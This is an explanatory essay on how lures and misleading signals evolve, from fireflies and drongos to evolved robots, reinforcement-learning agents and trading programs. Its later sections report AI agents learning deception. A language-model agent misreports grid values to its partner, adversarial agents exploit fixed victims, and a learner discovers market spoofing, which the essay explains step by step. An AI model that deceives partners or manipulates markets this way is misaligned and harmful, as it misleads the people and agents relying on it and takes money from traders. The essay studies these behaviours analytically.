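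Here *s* is how sensitive predators are to starvation, *a* is how often each predator attacks, *p* is the chance that an attack succeeds, the *N*s are population sizes, and the *m*s are death rates from causes unrelated to the hunt. The formula can be rearranged to show that selection is stronger on the prey when the share of prey deaths caused by this predator is larger than the share of predator deaths caused by failed hunting. If the predator causes one prey death in fifty, and failed hunting causes one predator death in five, selection is stronger on the predator.

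In a second model, predators and prey evolve running speeds, and the faster animal wins each encounter. When prey greatly outnumber predators, the predators can evolve to succeed in almost every attack. Populations in which almost every attack fails never evolved, because predators that rarely eat are under strong pressure to run faster.

McLean and colleagues modelled chases rather than lures, though they suggest that relative numbers should matter for mimicry as well. The checking model supports this. If predators are too rare to bring lures up to 5 per cent of signals, receivers should trust every signal without checking. A rare lure can keep working for a very long time, even if it kills, without any failure of evolution on the victim's side.

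### Can the cost of signalling keep signals honest?

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that animals can trust signals that handicap the sender. A weak peacock could grow a long tail, but carrying it might get him killed. In 1990 Alan Grafen showed mathematically that this can be stable, with every male growing a tail that reflects his quality, because a given tail harms a weak male more than a strong one.

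Later work has changed what "cost" means here. Chisausky and colleagues explain that honesty depends on what a lie would cost, and that honest signals may cost little or nothing. For example, some paper wasps have facial markings that reflect how well they fight. The markings probably take little energy to make, but other wasps attack a weak wasp that has a strong wasp's face. Chisausky and colleagues also reject the claim that every honest signal must be costly. Zahavi's mechanism is one possibility among several, and it is often hard to find in nature. Begging seems to cost the chicks of most bird species little, according to Quanta Magazine's *Hunger Game* (2013). Even the peacock's train is a doubtful example, because *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* cites a finding that males with longer trains take off faster.

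For lures, the condition is that *k* must be greater than *g*, so that a lure harms the sender more than it benefits her even when it works. A firefly's flash is unlikely to meet this condition. For the burden of flashing alone to deter predators, a few flashes would have to harm a *Photuris* female more than a meal benefits her, while remaining bearable for the females she imitates. This burden protects receivers best when lying is harder for the liar than honesty is for everyone else, as it may be for a weak peacock but is not for a predator that is good at imitating flashes.

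### Cheap talk

Economists have studied the other extreme, called cheap talk, in which sending a message takes no resources and the receiver cannot verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982, and *Cheap talk and strategic communication* (Heller, 2026) is an introduction to it. Cheap talk can still carry information when the sender and receiver want somewhat different things, but it carries less as their interests diverge.

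In a common textbook example, a seller knows the quality of a product, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer wants to pay a price equal to the quality, and the seller wants a price 0.1 higher. If the buyer believed exact statements, the seller would overstate the quality by 0.1, so the buyer cannot believe them. But the seller can credibly report one of two grades, "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The buyer responds by paying the average quality for that grade, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A seller with a product of quality 0.3 would like a price of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so sellers below that quality prefer the low grade and sellers above it prefer the high one. With these preferences, the seller can convey at most two grades. If the seller wanted a price 0.25 above the true quality, it could not credibly convey even two grades, and the buyer should ignore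 the message.

The seller in this example is vague but does not lure anyone. A predator and its prey want opposite things, so a receiver that knew a message came from a predator would learn nothing useful from it except to keep away. Lures can work as cheap talk only because receivers cannot tell them apart from the messages of senders that share their interests.

### Partly honest equilibria

Communication can settle into a stable mix of honesty and noise. Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger (2013), in *Between cheap and costly signals*, showed that partly honest communication does not need large signal costs and is at least as plausible as the traditional explanation. In Quanta Magazine's description of begging chicks, hungry chicks always beg and well-fed ones sometimes do. Parents never feed a silent chick, and they feed a begging one only some of the time.

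The lure model produces the same pattern if receivers cannot check signals. Lures rise to the 20 per cent limit, where responding and ignoring give the same average score, and receivers respond to one signal in ten (*k*/*g* again). On average, receivers then gain nothing from the signals. With the perfect check, which deducts 2 points, they average 7.5 points per signal.

Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, compared how easily full and partial honesty evolve. They simulated a game in which a child, either needy or healthy, can signal to a parent at the expense of its own fitness, and the parent can give the child a resource or keep it. They generated 1,000 versions of the game in which fully honest signalling was stable, and tried 1,000 starting populations in each. In almost half of these versions, hardly any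 of the starting populations evolved honest signalling. In a matching set of games where signalling reduced fitness less, partly honest signalling evolved much more often.

Partly honest signalling evolved most easily when signals carried a small penalty, but not an extremely small one. As the penalty approaches zero, parents respond so rarely that the result is hard to distinguish from no communication. Near the equilibrium, the populations also tend to cycle. More children exaggerate, parents stop giving, exaggeration stops helping the children, and parents become generous again. A single measurement of the rate of dishonesty could therefore be well above or below its long-run level.

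There is less evidence from real receivers. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes an experiment by Rubin and colleagues in which people played a signalling game with conflicting interests and developed partly informative communication. Animals are harder to test. Blue-footed boobies sometimes ignore an intensely begging chick for up to 20 minutes and then feed it, as if they respond to begging only some of the time. But Hugh Drummond, who studies them, told Quanta Magazine that the parents may be waiting for the food to digest enough to bring up.

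### Does deception limit itself?

Lures can remain a problem even though they stop working once they become common. Biologists call this frequency dependence: the success of a behaviour depends on how common it is. The effect is quite strong in the checking model. Dawkins and Guilford likewise expect cheats to persist at low frequencies, since receivers gain more from testing signals when cheats are common.

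Számadó (2017) notes in *When honesty and cheating pay off* that some earlier simulations of animal contests produced stable mixtures of honest animals and bluffers, while others did not.

The limit is also weak when each lure does little harm. If responding to a true signal gains 10 and responding to a lure loses only 1, responding is worthwhile on average until about 91 per cent of signals are lures. *Sensory bias and signal detection trade-offs maintain intersexual floral mimicry* (Russell, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar pattern in bees visiting flowers of one sex that mimic the other. The mimicry worked largely regardless of how common the mimics and their models were, although the bees learned to resist it to some extent. The small loss from a wasted visit may be part of the reason, but Russell and colleagues attribute the result to the bees' sensory biases and the difficulty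 of telling the flowers apart.

The number of lures can grow even when their share of signals is limited. At a limit of 5 per cent, there can be one lure for every 19 honest signals, so if honest signalling grows a hundredfold, luring can too. Dawkins and Guilford describe dishonest signals as parasites on honest ones for this reason. Each honest sender makes the signal a little more believable and cannot stop lurers from benefiting. More honest signalling can therefore leave each signal just as likely to be a lure as before.

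The same sender sometimes gives both honest and dishonest signals. *Why Animals Lie* (Rowell, Ellner and Reeve, 2006) models senders that deceive fairly often while listeners still believe them to some extent. The New York Times (2006) explains that the model has two listeners rather than the usual one. A sender may have good reason to be honest with one listener, while the other can exploit an honest signal. If both hear the same signal, honesty and deception can coexist.

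Frequency dependence also takes time to work, and a sender can use that time to change the signal. Suppose a receiver stops trusting a call after being fooled by it twice. If it judges each call separately, a sender with one call can fool it twice and a sender with 30 calls can fool it 60 times. Drongos seem to get some of this advantage by switching alarms. The receiver could distrust the sender instead of the call, but then it would also lose any true warnings from that sender. Over evolutionary time, the species with shorter generations doesn't always get ahead. In McLean and colleagues' second model, either side could lead.

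When the share of lures is near the limit, selection on how receivers respond is weak. If the limit is 20 per cent and lures make up 19 per cent of signals, an animal that always responds does only slightly better than one that never does. This could help explain why a population keeps some of its old response after lures become common, as the evolved robots kept some of their response to light.

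The victims of a fatal lure cannot learn from it. Suppose that 1,000 young moths each follow one scent, and 50 of the scents lead to a spider that never misses. The 950 survivors found what they were looking for, so nothing they experienced suggests that the signal is dangerous. The same would be true if 500 had died. Selection does act against following the scent, since dead moths leave no more offspring, but it works over generations and is weak if spiders kill only a small share of the moths. Survivors can learn directly only if they see others die or escape an attack themselves, so prey may learn to be careful from a predator that often misses.

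## Misleading signals in evolved robots and in agents trained by reinforcement learning

Biologists usually study false signals, such as a firefly's flash or a drongo's alarm, long after they first appeared. With robots, researchers can start from a population that has no signals and record what each generation does. They can also change who competes with whom and rerun the experiment from the start.

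### The robot arena

Floreano and colleagues put ten simulated robots in a square arena with three-metre sides, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both glowed red, and a robot could see them from anywhere in the arena. It could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under each one, which was grey for food and black for poison. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost a point if it was at the poison. Each group had ten one-minute trials.

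Every robot had a ring that could light up blue and a camera that could detect blue light from all directions. Lighting the ring carried no penalty, but only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed one another away. A robot that drew others to the food therefore risked losing its own place.

A small neural network controlled each robot. Its ten inputs registered food, poison, and the amount of red and blue light coming from each of four directions. Its three outputs set the speeds of the two tracks and switched the blue light on or off. Every input connected directly to every output, and the robot's artificial genes set the strengths of these 30 connections. The strengths were random in the first generation, so the robots started with no built-in rules for how to move or what to look for.

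The population consisted of 1,000 robots in 100 groups. After each generation the researchers kept 200 robots, recombined and mutated their genes, and made the next 1,000. They did this for 500 generations and varied two things:

- **The level of selection.** Under individual selection, they kept the 200 robots with the highest scores. Under group selection, they kept every robot in the 20 best groups.
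- **Relatedness (*r*)**, which measures genetic similarity within a group. It was 1 when all ten robots were identical copies and 0 when the researchers grouped robots at random.

That gives four combinations, and the researchers evolved 20 separate populations for each. For comparison, they evolved populations whose blue lights did not work.

### When the lights helped and when they hurt

Mitri's doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (2009), reports that in three of the four combinations, robots with working lights scored between 7.1 and 16.7 per cent higher than robots without them. In the fourth, unrelated robots under individual selection scored 4.7 per cent lower with lights than without.

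Identical robots can share food and still pass on the same genes, because a robot that loses its place at the food loses it to a copy of itself. Under group selection, reproduction depends on the group's average score, so a robot gains little by doing better than its neighbours. Only unrelated robots under individual selection have a clear reason to keep others away from the food.

The cooperative robots used the light in different ways. Among identical robots under group selection, 12 of the 20 populations evolved to shine near the food and approach blue light. The other eight evolved to shine near the poison, and in seven of these the robots avoided blue light. Shining near the food worked better, with an average score of about 260 against 197. But none of these populations switched strategies in the last 200 generations, because changing either the shining or the response would have disrupted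 the communication. Blue light had no inherent meaning, so a robot could exploit it only once others responded to it predictably.

### How an honest cue could become a lure

Unrelated, individually selected robots tended to shine when far from the food in all 20 populations. In 17 of the 20, they still tended to approach blue light.

Floreano and colleagues propose that blue light began as an honest cue, given off by the robots crowded around the food. They tested this step by forcing robots to emit light at random throughout their evolution, and those robots did become attracted to blue light. The next step, from cue to misleading signal, was the researchers' interpretation. It fits the finding that the robots' attraction to the light weakened over the last 200 generations, as expected if following the light was becoming less useful.

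Mitri and colleagues examined this combination more closely in 2009, using almost the same robots with 33 connections instead of 30. They wanted to know how much the blue light revealed about the food at each point in the robots' evolution. They divided each robot's view into four quarters, ranked the quarters from most to least blue, and recorded how often the food lay in each. From these proportions, *p*₁ to *p*₄, they calculated the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

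*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + *p*₃ ln *p*₃ + *p*₄ ln *p*₄).

Their index of information is (*H*<sub>max</sub> − *H*)/*H*<sub>max</sub>, where *H*<sub>max</sub> is ln 4, or about 1.39. The index is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if the amount of blue light always shows which quarter the food is in. An index of 0.12 would mean, for example, that the food was in the bluest quarter 52 per cent of the time and in each of the others 16 per cent of the time. A robot that guessed at random would be right 25 per cent of the time.

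When the researchers let the shining evolve, the index rose to 0.12 and then fell.

| Generation | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Robots shone about half the time, wherever they were |
| 16 | The light revealed most about the food (index 0.12) |
| 36 | Attraction to blue light stopped rising and began to fall |
| 46 | The steep fall in information ended |
| 53 onwards | Robots shone less near the food than near the poison or, in almost every generation, elsewhere |
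| 500 | The light still revealed a little, and robots were still slightly attracted to it |

The robots never hid the food completely, because hiding it mattered less as more of them did it. While light was a good sign of food, rivals followed it and were likely to crowd a robot that shone near the food, so selection against shining there was strong. As robots stopped shining near the food, light became a poorer sign of it and rivals followed it less, so a robot that still shone there lost less by doing so. Mutation kept producing such robots, and selection became too weak to remove them all.

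The evolved robots varied widely in their behavior. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent never emitted light near the food, while 11.2 per cent did so for more than half the time they were there. About a third avoided blue light, and slightly more than a third were attracted to it at least twice as strongly as the average robot.

A crowd of robots can also reveal where the food is, even if each robot seldom shines its light. Suppose eight robots are at the food and each shines 12 per cent of the time, while two are still searching and each shines half the time. On average, about one light is on at the food and one elsewhere in the arena. When Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate a hundredfold, robots near the food shone 8 per cent of the time instead of 12. But the light revealed just as much as before, because the robots had also become better at finding the food, so more of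 them gathered there.

### A lure or concealment?

Robots that turn off their lights near the food are concealing information, but the light they shine elsewhere is harder to classify. The 2007 article called it deceptive. Mitri revised this in her thesis, concluding that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" but concealed information by suppressing their signals.

The light clearly meets two of the four conditions for a harmful lure. Robots approached it, and they did so because blue light had been a useful guide to food and was still slightly useful. It is less clear whether approaching it left them worse off and whether the robots shining it gained as a result.

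The lower scores of populations with working lights suggest some harm. So does a later experiment by Mitri, Floreano and Keller, reported in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, in which unrelated robots did worse than robots that could not see blue light. The article attributes this to the loss of information about the food, but that explanation seems incomplete, because robots that cannot see the light never had this information. Either responding to the light must be harmful in some way, or the ability to respond must make good foraging harder to evolve.

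Comparing robots within a population suggests a smaller effect. Mitri's thesis rates each robot's response from −1 (always avoids the light) to 1 (always approaches it). The best performers had a response of 0.09, close to ignoring the light, but 97.7 per cent of robots had responses that did about equally well. The other 2.3 per cent responded more extremely and scored almost nothing, and Mitri attributes the populations' lower scores to them. By a rough calculation, they would lower the average by only about 2 per cent, which may explain about half of the 4.7 per cent loss.

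The evidence is weakest on whether the signal benefits the sender. The robots evolved to shine less than they had at the start, and the drop was greatest near the food. If shining far from the food were a good way to divert rivals, they should have evolved to do more of it. Selection against shining near the food could explain why most of the light was elsewhere, even if selection never favoured shining far from it.

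The later experiment gives some evidence the other way, since unrelated robots shone more near the poison and in the rest of the arena than related robots did. Selection may have favoured misleading rivals, but it would also have discouraged related robots from shining in those places, where their light could mislead their own copies. A better comparison would be with robots that cannot see blue light, because their rivals cannot be diverted by it. If unrelated robots that can see the light shine away from the food more often than blind ones do, selection probably favours the diversion. Mitri and colleagues did evolve blind robots, but their article compares where robots shone only among sighted ones.

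The light away from the food is therefore a possible but weak diversionary lure. It is a less certain example than the drongo's false alarm, which clearly gets the drongo food.

### Did the robots call poison food?

Abrams overstated the results in *80. Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie*, an item in *Discover* magazine, which described "cheater" robots that lit up to tell the others that the poison was food and then went off to eat without lighting up. The last part is close to the truth, since most robots stayed dark at the food, but neither experiment found robots advertising the poison as food. The robots shone less near the food than near the poison, but they also shone in the rest of the arena, and a robot that lit up at the poison was losing points there itself.

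Both press and research accounts have simplified the results of the 2009 experiment. Yong's (2009) National Geographic report is titled *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, but it mostly describes robots becoming more secretive. These robots competed as individuals, including against others in their own group. When whole groups competed, they evolved helpful signals. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) instead says that teams of robots developed deceptive strategies to mislead competitors.

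### Relatedness by degrees

The first experiment compared only identical and unrelated robots. To test intermediate cases, Mitri and colleagues evolved robots at five levels of relatedness, always under individual selection. Each group had eight robots, and the food had room for six. The researchers defined relatedness as the probability that a robot receiving a signal is a clone of the sender. In a group of seven clones and one stranger, for example, relatedness is 7/8 × 6/7, or 0.75.

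Researchers evolved 30 populations of robots at each level of relatedness and measured how reliably blue light pointed to the food, counting only the moments when a robot could see blue light. Reliability rose with relatedness (a correlation of 0.58), and so did the robots' scores (0.64), although scores were no higher at a relatedness of 1 than at 0.75. Relatedness made no significant difference to scores among robots that could not see blue light, so its effect seems to have come through the signals.

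How often robots emitted light was a poor guide to how honest their signals were. Populations that emitted more light scored higher when the robots were identical (a correlation of 0.88) but lower when the robots were unrelated (−0.49). Judging whether more signalling was good or bad requires knowing where the robots emitted light or how others responded to it.

Mitri and colleagues also tried deducting 0.04 points for each moment a robot shone its light. The signals' reliability still depended on relatedness in much the same way. A flat penalty like this does little to favour honesty, because it is the same for misleading and helpful lights.

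Bacteria show a similar pattern. *Conflict of interest and signal interference* describes a selection experiment with bacteria that coordinate by releasing a chemical signal. Populations that evolved at lower relatedness showed less activity in a gene for making the signal. The experiment tested whether cheats exploit signals others produce, which would be free-riding rather than luring. In robotics, *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* makes the general point that a swarm does its task better when each robot's interests are closer to the group's.

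### What simple robots can show

Concealment and misleading lights can arise without any plan to mislead, because a network with 30 connections cannot form one. The experiments are also good evidence that competition between unrelated individuals causes the loss of helpful signals, because the researchers changed who competed and kept the arena the same.

The experiments provide much less evidence about how often this would happen elsewhere. The researchers chose a single food source, too little room around it, and a light that every robot could see. The robots could not recognise one another, so a robot could not learn to distrust one that had misled it, as a Siberian jay might. Mitri suggests trying several food sources, because robots might then prefer a place with moderate light, where there was food but still some room.

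The robots evolved in a physics simulation. Floreano and colleagues then loaded evolved genes into real robots, which behaved in the same way. The light revealed the food because robots that found food stayed there, though nobody had programmed this. Realistic bodies were unexpectedly useful here, because a simpler model might have left this effect out. But Mitri also warns that surprising results can be artefacts of a particular robot, with no parallel in nature.

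### Agents that learn to talk to rivals

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. Researchers have used it to study whether agents with conflicting interests will start to communicate at all.

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao and colleagues, 2018), pairs of agents bargained over how to divide some goods. At each turn an agent could propose a split and send a message of arbitrary symbols. If the pair did not agree within ten turns, neither agent got anything. Agents that cared only about their own reward did not learn to negotiate with the symbols and coordinated only through their proposals. Agents that were also rewarded for their partner's gains learned to use the messages. The review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes a similar failure among self-interested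 agents in a different kind of game.

The selfish agents' symbols started out meaningless, so listeners had no reason to respond to them, and senders had little reason to make them informative for a rival. A lure exploits a response that usually benefits the listener, so lures were absent because the agents had no such response, not because they had learned to resist lies. The robots could evolve such a response because their crowding at the food made blue light informative before any robot had evolved to signal with it.

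*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) later showed that the deadlock is not inevitable. It varied how far the interests of a sender and a receiver overlapped. Agents learned to communicate even when they were partly in competition, and they communicated more when their interests overlapped more. The study also distinguishes communication from manipulation, and finds that in Cao and colleagues' bargaining game both agents have to benefit for communication to emerge. An occasional message could still harm the receiver. But receivers that keep learning should stop listening if messages harm them on average, so successful communication in these games is not evidence of luring.

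Competition between teams differs from competition between individuals because teammates still share a goal. *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020) found that competition between teams improved communication within them, much as group selection led robots to evolve helpful signals.

Agents built on language models start with words that already have meaning. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one of these agents slightly misreported the values of squares on a grid so that its partner chose worse squares and left the best for later.

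### Learned mimicry

Another way to break the deadlock is to give receivers some signals that are already worth following. *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (Cope and McBurney, 2024) did this in a small grid world. Two agents had to stand on the same square as a resource to collect it. Resources sometimes gave off signals, and an agent could tell roughly which direction a signal came from but not what had sent it.

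To see why this helps, suppose that a signal can mean one of four things and that half of the signals come from the resources, which are always right. The other half come from a partner that has learned nothing yet and signals at random. A listener that takes every signal at face value is right with probability

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625,

compared with 0.25 for guessing. So the listener learns to respond, and the partner then has a reason to imitate the resources' signals.

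Cope and McBurney's agents learned to imitate the resources. When agents trained by reinforcement learning had one signal in common with the resources, they earned an average reward of 11.9, compared with 9.8 when they had none in common. Sharing a signal also made the results more consistent between runs. But when they shared every signal, the average was only 8.5, probably because it helps to know whether a signal came from a resource or a partner. The agents imitated the resources more as their performance rose sharply, then less once it levelled out.

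The listener follows a copied signal, but the two agents share their rewards, so the copy is there to help both of them. This mimicry is therefore not a lure, but it is relevant to the study of lures because a selfish agent could exploit the same learned response.

Spiegel, Gelfond and Konidaris (2025), in *Visual Theory of Mind Enables the Invention of Proto-Writing*, tested selfish signalling. Their example is an animal that imitates a predator's screech to scare others away from food, much as a drongo does. Five agents first learned to recognise handwritten digits, earning a reward for the right response to each. The researchers then gradually mixed in pictures that the agents had drawn themselves, using two curved lines. A sender earned a reward if its picture tricked a receiver into responding, and the receiver was penalised.

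The first pictures looked random. As receivers became pickier, senders drew more convincing digits, until they were producing close copies of real ones. These pictures meet all four conditions for a harmful lure: they draw out a response, the response harms the receiver, it benefits the sender, and the lure works because responding to digits usually benefits the receiver.

But the researchers built the conflict into the rewards. They rewarded senders directly for tricking others, and more so when the receiver was confident, which encouraged typical-looking digits. The experiment shows that agents can learn to make a lure by trial and error, but not that they would start luring if they were rewarded only for collecting food or making money.

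In another run, the researchers rewarded deception for 300 rounds of training, then switched to rewarding cooperation. The digits turned into abstract, unrecognizable symbols. A receiver that benefits from understanding a signal will work to interpret it, so a sender with the same interests can stop producing a perfect copy.

A sender must also be able to make the copy. Two curves are enough to imitate a digit, but Spiegel and colleagues point out that a more complex image may be impossible to fake with such simple tools. Agents that exchange text do not have this problem, since any of them can reproduce a message exactly.

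### Training against an opponent that cannot adapt

The receivers in the digit experiment kept learning while senders tried to trick them. Victims that have stopped learning are easier to trick. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a team of agents first learned to cooperate by exchanging messages. The researchers then fixed the team's behaviour and trained one self-interested agent that used the same channel. It learned to send messages that benefited itself at the team's expense.

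This comes close to a lure. The team had learned to respond to messages because they were useful during training, and the new agent exploited that. But the messages were strings of numbers, so it is hard to tell whether a harmful one worked by imitating a useful message or by confusing the network that received it, which would be closer to jamming. The team also had no chance to adapt, so the experiment cannot show whether the messages would have kept working.

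In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave and colleagues (2020) trained agents to beat fixed opponents in simulated physical contests between two humanoid bodies. The agents exchanged no messages. In one contest, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The trained blocker collapsed on the ground in an odd position instead of blocking, and the runner, which could usually cope with a normal opponent, often fell over.

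The researchers then hid the blocker's position from the runner, an unusually direct test of whether a victim would do better to ignore what it sees. The runner did much better against the collapsing blocker but worse against ordinary ones. Even so, the collapsed body is a doubtful lure, because it did not seem to imitate anything the runner had learned to respond to. It put the runner's network into an unfamiliar state, which again is more like jamming.

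The same approach worked against KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the adversary. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded it. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones.

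On the definition used here, this attack exploits a blind spot and is not a lure, although it looks more like bait because KataGo kept playing moves that would normally be good. The adversary's stones change the position on the board as well as acting as signals. KataGo needed to judge them correctly and could not have done better by ignoring them. If this attack counted as a lure, so would most traps in most games.

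*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three ways to defend KataGo: training on positions like those in the attack, repeated training against new adversaries, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood adversaries newly trained to beat the defended program.

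## Bait orders and lure transactions among trading programs

A trading program can ignore other traders' orders and rely on its own estimate of what a share is worth, whereas a Go program has to take account of its opponent's stones. Researchers can therefore measure, in money, whether a trading program would have done better to ignore a signal.

### How spoofing works

An exchange keeps a list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. This list is the order book. Each entry is a limit order, which gives a quantity and the worst price its owner will accept. Traders can see the book and can cancel their own orders. Suppose that a share is worth $100.00 and the book looks like this:

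| Order | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $100.10 | 300 |
| Sell | $100.05 | 200 |
| Buy | $99.95 | 300 |
| Buy | $99.90 | 400 |

When buy orders greatly outnumber sell orders, the price is likely to rise, so some programs buy when they see this. A spoofer exploits them by posting large orders that it means to cancel. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, sets out the usual steps, which in this market could go as follows:

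1. The spoofer buys the 200 shares on sale at $100.05.
2. It posts an order to buy 5,000 shares at $99.94, just below the best buy order. Buyers now seem to want 5,700 shares, and only 300 are for sale.
3. A program that reads the book predicts a rise. It buys the 300 shares at $100.10 and offers $100.20 for 200 more.
4. The spoofer sells its 200 shares to the program at $100.20 and cancels the order for 5,000.

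The program paid $50,070 for shares worth $50,000, so it lost $70. The spoofer made $30. The other $40 went to the traders who sold the first 500 shares, who had only left their orders in the book.

The large order meets all four conditions for a harmful lure. It drew the program into buying, the program lost money as a result, the spoofer gained, and the trick works because most large buy orders come from traders who want to buy. The lure is extractive because the spoofer ends up with some of the program's money.

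Spoofing has its own risk, because the large order is a real offer until the spoofer cancels it. If bad news cut the share's value to $99.50 and other traders sold to the spoofer before it could cancel, it would lose $2,200 on the 5,000 shares it bought at $99.94, more than 70 times the $30 it hoped to make.

Spoofing is illegal in the United States. Byrd notes that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets there, filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including one with a record $920 million settlement.

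### Why traders keep reading the book

Traders could protect themselves by ignoring the order book. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) tested what that would cost them, using a larger version of a simulated market from Wang and Wellman's earlier paper of the same title.

The market had 28 or 65 ordinary traders, each with an uncertain estimate of what the asset was worth. Some set their prices from that estimate alone. Others also used recent orders and trades to work out how likely the market was to accept each price, then chose the price with the best expected gain. The spoofer kept a buy order for 200 units one step below the best buy price. Each side of the order book usually held about 12 units with 28 traders, or about 30 with 65.

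This order raised prices. In the smaller markets, the traders that read the book lost a combined 184 points on average, while those that ignored it gained 19. In the larger markets, the readers lost 238 and the others gained 40. The readers' losses were only about 1 per cent of all the gains that trading could have produced in the smaller markets, and half a per cent in the larger ones. As in the worked example, some of the victims' money went to bystanders.

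The researchers then let the traders choose their strategies and looked for mixtures in which no trader would gain by switching. In most of the nine kinds of market they tried, at least some traders read the order book when there was no spoofer. Fewer did so when a spoofer was present, but some still did, and the market could still be spoofed.

Spoofing would fool nobody if every trader ignored the order book. But when Wang and colleagues removed the strategies that read the book from markets without a spoofer, traders generally earned less and prices followed the asset's true value less closely. The main exceptions were some larger markets in which traders' own estimates were very poor. Traders keep reading the book because it benefits them on average, just as babblers benefit on average from fleeing when they hear drongo alarms.

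Spoofing is safer in Wang and colleagues' simulations than in real markets. Their ordinary traders bought and sold one unit at a time and the spoofer could react instantly, so nobody could ever accept the spoofer's large order. The simulations show how spoofing affects a market, but they provide little evidence of how often a trader would think it worth the risk.

Spoofing is also less of a threat in busy markets. In *The Effect of Liquidity*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that spoofing earned much less and harmed other traders less in simulated markets with high liquidity, where traders can easily buy and sell without moving the price. Spoofing also persists in the mathematical model that Williams and Skrzypacz (2021) present in *Spoofing in Equilibrium*. Their model predicts that it will be most common at intermediate liquidity and less common in both the busiest and the thinnest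 markets.

### Do learning programs discover manipulation?

The spoofer in those simulations followed a rule that the researchers wrote. In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) gave his trading program no strategy to start with. The program was a list of 800 actions, each to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. A genetic algorithm kept, recombined and mutated the most profitable lists, much as the robot researchers did with their robots' genes. It ran for 1,500 generations on 10,000 lists, in a simulated market with 900 other traders.

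Following its best list, the program bought heavily near the start and pushed the price up. Trend-following traders kept the price rising after the program had almost stopped buying, and the program sold its shares at the higher prices. This is market manipulation but not spoofing, because the purchases were real. It is also a harmful lure if following trends was usually profitable for those traders, but Mizuta did not test whether it was.

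Mizuta then repeated the search with prices that the program could not affect. Developers often test a strategy this way by running it on historical prices, which is called backtesting. This time the program simply tended to buy while the price was below the share's underlying value. It had no way to learn that its own trades could move the market.

Mizuta ran the full search only once, and every list faced the same 900 traders making the same random choices, so the program could fit its trades to one particular series of events. The other traders were also easy to lead, since they could give recent trends a weight as high as 100 but never gave underlying value a weight above 1. Mizuta set out to show that a program could find manipulation without being told to, and one success is enough to show that, but not to estimate how often it would happen.

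Byrd's experiment is closer to spoofing. His simulated market had 500 traders that made random offers around their own valuations, 500 that compared the price with their own estimate of value, and ten fast traders that predicted prices from the order book. He added a reinforcement learner and rewarded it only for trading profit, minus a small fee for each request it sent to the exchange. One version could only buy or sell at the going price, while the other could also post buy orders slightly below the market and cancel them.

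| Average profit per trader per day | Learner cannot post and cancel | Learner can post and cancel (1,500 shares) |
|---|---|---|
| The learner | $405 | $120,997 |
| Fastest trader that reads the book | $2,123 | −$101,012 |
| Nine other fast traders | −$1,776 | −$546,697 |
| 500 traders using value estimates | −$32 | $2,068 |
| 500 traders making random offers | $59 | $7,732 |

Byrd had already trained a detector on orders from a spoofer he wrote by hand. On a scale from 0 to 1, the detector gave the second learner's orders an average score of 0.755 and the first learner's almost 0. He concludes that the second learner had discovered spoofing, although its reward had no term for it.

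The ten fast traders together lost about $5 million a day. The learner received only about 2.4 per cent of that, and nearly all the rest went to the thousand slower traders. A regulator that used the spoofer's profit to estimate the harm would miss most of the victims' losses.

The fast traders in Byrd's market never changed their strategy, even when most of them were losing half a million dollars a day. Real firms would stop much sooner, and some of the traders in Wang and colleagues' market did stop reading the book. Byrd had checked beforehand that a spoofer could make money using the actions he gave the learner. His result is good evidence that a program can find spoofing when it is profitable, but the result does not show how often spoofing is profitable against traders that adapt.

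### What more recent work adds

*The Agentic Regulator*, a 2025 review, overstates the evidence when it concludes from earlier simulations that spoofing by trading agents "arises often". It describes two learning traders, Byrd's and one that, by Byrd's account, learned to disguise spoofing as ordinary trading. The second is therefore not an example of a program that discovered spoofing while seeking profit.

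In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) placed a learner in a market where a formula set the price. Large trades moved the price only slightly more than small ones. A trade of ten units had about 26 per cent more lasting effect than a trade of one. If direct trading costs were low enough, a trader could therefore profit by pushing the price up with a run of small purchases and then selling everything at once.

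After 500 practice rounds, the learner bought for 20 steps and sold on the last. When prices were moderately volatile, it made a profit and did better than a method that knew the right formula but had to estimate its parameters from limited data. When prices were very volatile, neither method found a profitable manipulation. The reward favoured buying first, and the learner sold first when the researchers reversed the sign. No other traders took part, so the experiment shows that a program can learn to exploit the way prices move, but not that it can learn to mislead anyone.

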